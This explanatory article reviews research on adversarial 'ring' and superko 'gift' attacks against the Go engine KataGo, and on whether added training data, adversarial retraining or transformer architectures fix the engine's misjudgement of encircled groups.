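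All four explanations can be true at once. A faulty rule may have survived training because rings are rare. Both sides would then leave doomed rings alone in self-play, which would produce wrong results, and the capture would take too many moves for the search to find.

These explanations conflict only if one of them is supposed to be the whole cause. If missing data were the only problem, training on a varied sample of rings should also protect KataGo against new sizes and arrangements. A commenter in the online discussion imagines instead that the network can't recognise rings in general. It might then learn to avoid them in one corner, lose to them in another, and forget how to avoid them in the first corner while learning to avoid them in the second.

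## What happened when the missing positions were added to training

If KataGo misjudges rings only because its training games lacked them, adding rings should correct its estimates. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its ordinary self-play, and researchers retrained a copy of KataGo in games against an adversary. Researchers have also tried changing the network's architecture.

Researchers can test a retrained network against the old adversary or a new one. If the old adversary stops winning, the network has learned to handle the positions that this adversary creates. A new adversary, trained against the retrained network, searches for rings that the network still misjudges, so it tests whether the network has learned about rings in general. Even if the new adversary wins, the cause could still be missing data, because its rings may also have been absent from training. The question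 then is how far a ring can differ from the training examples before the network misjudges it.

### KataGo's seeded games

KataGo already added missing positions to its training by starting 14% of its self-play games from positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*). Early versions misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening sequence, until the developers added positions from it. Missing data explain this weakness well, since an engine that Tseng and colleagues trained without these positions lost to a professional who played the same sequence.

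In December 2022, hand-written ring positions based on the original adversary's strategy became the starting point for 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. Online players then found other arrangements of rings, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays both sides from these positions and is not given the correct result, so it would have learned nothing useful from the games if it had always missed the capture.

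The original adversary eventually stopped winning. This supports the missing-data explanation and suggests that KataGo's self-play results from ring positions were correct often enough to learn from. The improvement took several hundred million training steps, either because seeded games were rare or because many of their results were wrong at first.

But further training soon made the adversary effective again. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it against a network from May 2023, and Tseng and colleagues trained new versions against two later networks. The table shows how often each adversary beat the network it was trained to beat.

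| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate, 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

The adversaries differed in their training, so the rising win rates don't show that KataGo became easier to attack. The last adversary also beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained specifically against that network won 27%, even though it had almost four times as much fine-tuning.

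In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December network. That adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May network, which was trained with the added positions. Tseng and colleagues then trained a final adversary, which built larger, oblong rings and won most of its games against the May network. These rings also worked against the December network, so the weakness predated the added positions.

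Pelrine, who had carried out the original attack, confirmed this by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits using the rings from its own adversary. Using the larger rings, he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

This pattern could mean that the network learned exceptions for particular rings but kept a faulty rule for the others, or that the added positions included too few large rings. The seeded games were a tiny share of the training data, but there may still have been many of them. Between the last network before seeding and the December 2023 network, KataGo generated about 870 million training positions. If even 0.08% of these came from seeded games, that would be about 700,000 positions. However, many of them shared a starting position or a game result, so they may have varied less than the same number of independent positions would.

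The seeding seems to have reduced the variety of attacks that worked. The adversary trained against the December network nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, while the original adversary's rings varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect the newer adversary had to specialise because fewer attacks still succeeded.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December network that doesn't involve a ring. They started from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to attack rings, and trained it against the new network. This training used about 6% as much computing power as KataGo's. The retrained adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move.

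The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would then capture one stone back, but superko forbids it. The adversary uses the extra move to save a group that was dead.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the research project's website, describes one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 206 it first offered a gift of two stones, which did no harm, and it repeated the offer several times. At move 344, the same kind of gift revived a whole group of the adversary's stones. KataGo lost the game because of another gift at move 366.

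A rule that counts liberties or eyes twice around a ring can't explain this mistake. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its input marks the moves they forbid, but it may have lacked practice in positions where such a gift revives a group. After the developer added positions from this attack to the training data in February 2024, the adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0% (0 of 200 games).

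The result is evidence that missing data caused this error, but the test was easier than the one the ring defence failed. Tseng and colleagues do not report training a new gift adversary against the repaired network, so a variant of the attack might still work.

The gift attack also became much less effective as KataGo searched more, and its effectiveness fell sharply after about 1,024 visits. The damage follows within a few moves of the gift, so a moderate search can find it. Pelrine could carry out the attack when KataGo used one visit, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

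### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Ring positions made up only a small share of KataGo's training, and their results came from KataGo's own play. In a second experiment, Tseng and colleagues changed both. Over nine rounds, they retrained the 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten. In each round, the network played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and the researchers then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved network.

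That share is 225 times KataGo's initial seeding rate of 0.08%. The adversary could also capture rings reliably, so if the victim left a doomed ring undefended, the recorded result was usually a loss for the victim. Wrong self-play results were therefore much less of a problem in these games.

Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also continued to beat the earlier adversaries, whose games remained in its training data. But it rarely won every game, even though these adversaries play Go poorly apart from their one trick. It also remained vulnerable when it searched very little.

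Some of the learning carried over to unfamiliar rings. The victims had never played the adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, but they became steadily better at resisting it over the first four rounds, after which they stopped improving.

The researchers then tested the final victim against three adversaries it had not met in training. One was the last adversary in the series, fine-tuned after the final round of defence. They trained the other two only against the final victim, starting one from an early version of the original adversary and the other from a late version.

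| Adversary | Win rate, 512 visits | Win rate, 4,096 visits | Win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last in the series | not listed | 59% | 42% |
| New, from the early version | 81% | 4% | not listed |
| New, from the late version | 91% | 5% | not listed |

All three adversaries won by capturing rings. This is most striking for the one that started from the early version, which had not yet learned to attack rings. Training from the same starting point had produced the gift attack against KataGo, but against this victim it produced a ring attack, even though the victim had been through nine rounds of training on rings.

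The rings in these attacks differ in size and position, and especially in the group inside them. The adversary built a very large inner group in the second round and a small diamond-shaped one in the last. These differences hardly matter to a human, because an amateur can nearly always defend against the attacks by capturing the inner group before the adversary captures the ring. The victim evidently did not learn such a general defense from its training.

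Nearly a fifth of the victim's games were against an opponent that attacked with rings and punished the victim's mistakes. This is evidence that neither a shortage of ring games nor wrong self-play results alone can explain the problem.

Missing data could still be part of the explanation. Each round used a single adversary with a fairly uniform style, so the victim trained on many rings of only a few kinds. The tic-tac-toe training could cover every position, but these nine rounds could not, so unfamiliar kinds of ring remained. Tseng and colleagues think that a sufficiently large collection of attacks might protect an engine fully, but the computing power needed to find attacks limited their own experiment. The nine rounds of attack took 18 times as much as the nine rounds of defence.

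The retraining was also short and used a tenth of KataGo's default learning rate. It added about 256 million training steps, roughly 2% of the 11.8 billion the network had already completed. A network may need more retraining than this to replace a rule that has worked in nearly all its previous games. Training from scratch with varied rings would be a fairer test of whether the right data can prevent the error.

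Extra search helped the victim more against some adversaries than others. With eight times as many visits, its losses to the first new adversary fell from 81% to 4%, so more search could expose most of those traps. Against the last adversary in the series, 16 times as many visits reduced its losses only from 59% to 42%. That adversary had also trained for about five times as long as the first new one, so the defence may have made effective attacks take more training to find without eliminating them.

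The defence made the network slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final victim was about 107 Elo points below the original network, though still far above human level.

### A transformer trained by self-play

Wu's proposed explanation is based on how a convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points. A transformer's attention mechanism lets any part of the board influence any other within a single layer. If this neighbour-to-neighbour passing were essential to the error, a transformer should avoid the error.

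Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. It had 16 layers and divided the board into squares of two by two points. They trained it only on games it played against itself. They estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

An adversary fine-tuned against this engine beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack at 65,536 visits and found this easier than beating KataGo's retrained networks.

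The researchers also trained a convolutional network with the same self-play settings for comparison. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness was not specific to transformers. However, the convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have been slightly more robust than a convolutional network of equal strength.

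A lack of depth is unlikely to explain why the transformer misjudged large groups, though a much deeper transformer might still behave differently. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a ring position on an 11×11 board, where the distances are short. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, that chance dropped to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the complete ring correctly.

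These results weaken the version of Wu's account that depends on a convolutional network. A faulty rule of another kind is still possible, since a transformer can also learn a shortcut that works for ordinary groups.

The experiment is weak evidence against missing data as the cause of the error, because it changed the architecture without adding ring positions to the training data. The transformer's training did not include KataGo's existing seeded positions either. The transformer's vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of decreasing, so more self-play of the same kind did not correct the error.

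### Hybrid networks trained on human games

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a hybrid network for full-size Go with three transformer blocks placed among seven convolutional blocks. They compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players, not from self-play.

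The researchers used 24 of the original adversary's games against KataGo, each containing a ring. They first recorded each network's prediction of who would own the ring's stones at the end, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each network then played 720 games against the adversary from positions in which a ring had already begun to form.

| Network | Mean squared error on ring ownership | Games in which the attack succeeded |
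|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.58 | 70.4% |
| Hybrid | 1.07 | 23.9% |

As in the tic-tac-toe experiment, the largest possible squared error is 4, and a network that always output 0 would have an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong about many rings. The hybrid did much better, but on average it was no more accurate than a network that always output 0.

Because both networks learned from the same games, the gap between them indicates that architecture affects how a network judges rings that are rare or absent in its training data. The hybrid was also better at ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Its predictions of whether the group would escape were 80.0% accurate, compared with 59.2% for the convolutional network. This suggests that the hybrid handles long-range patterns better in general.

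The comparison also bears on self-play, which Tseng and colleagues considered a likely remaining cause. The convolutional network of Ju and colleagues never played itself in training, but it misjudged rings too, so the error doesn't require wrong self-play results. It might require missing data, since large rings are also rare in games between strong humans.

The hybrid's advantage over the convolutional network is harder to interpret as a defence. The adversary had trained against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the hybrid. KataGo's retrained networks also resisted the original adversary until researchers fine-tuned that adversary. The hybrid was also stronger overall, which may explain some of its success in the ring games. It won 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

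### KataGo since the May 2024 network

The network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was not the strongest available even in May 2024, because KataGo had begun to release larger networks. Version 1.16.0 later introduced a new way of generating training data, according to the release notes, *New Training Data Gen, Metal Support, Many Bugfixes*, so the current share of seeded games may differ from the figures above.

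In April 2026, KataGo added a much larger network to its training website. Judging by its name, it has 40 blocks and 768 channels, compared with 18 and 384 in the May 2024 network. By August 2026, KataGo had also released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the commercial Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes the strongest of them as significantly better than its predecessor with the same amount of search.

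If KataGo still seeds its self-play with ring positions, these transformers combine two changes that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately. They tested a transformer trained without ring positions and convolutional KataGo networks trained with them. Beating the existing adversaries would not show that the new networks evaluate rings correctly, because the December 2023 and May 2024 networks both resisted older adversaries and then lost to new ones. A convincing test would be to train a new adversary against one of the new networks and measure how often the adversary wins when the network searches deeply.
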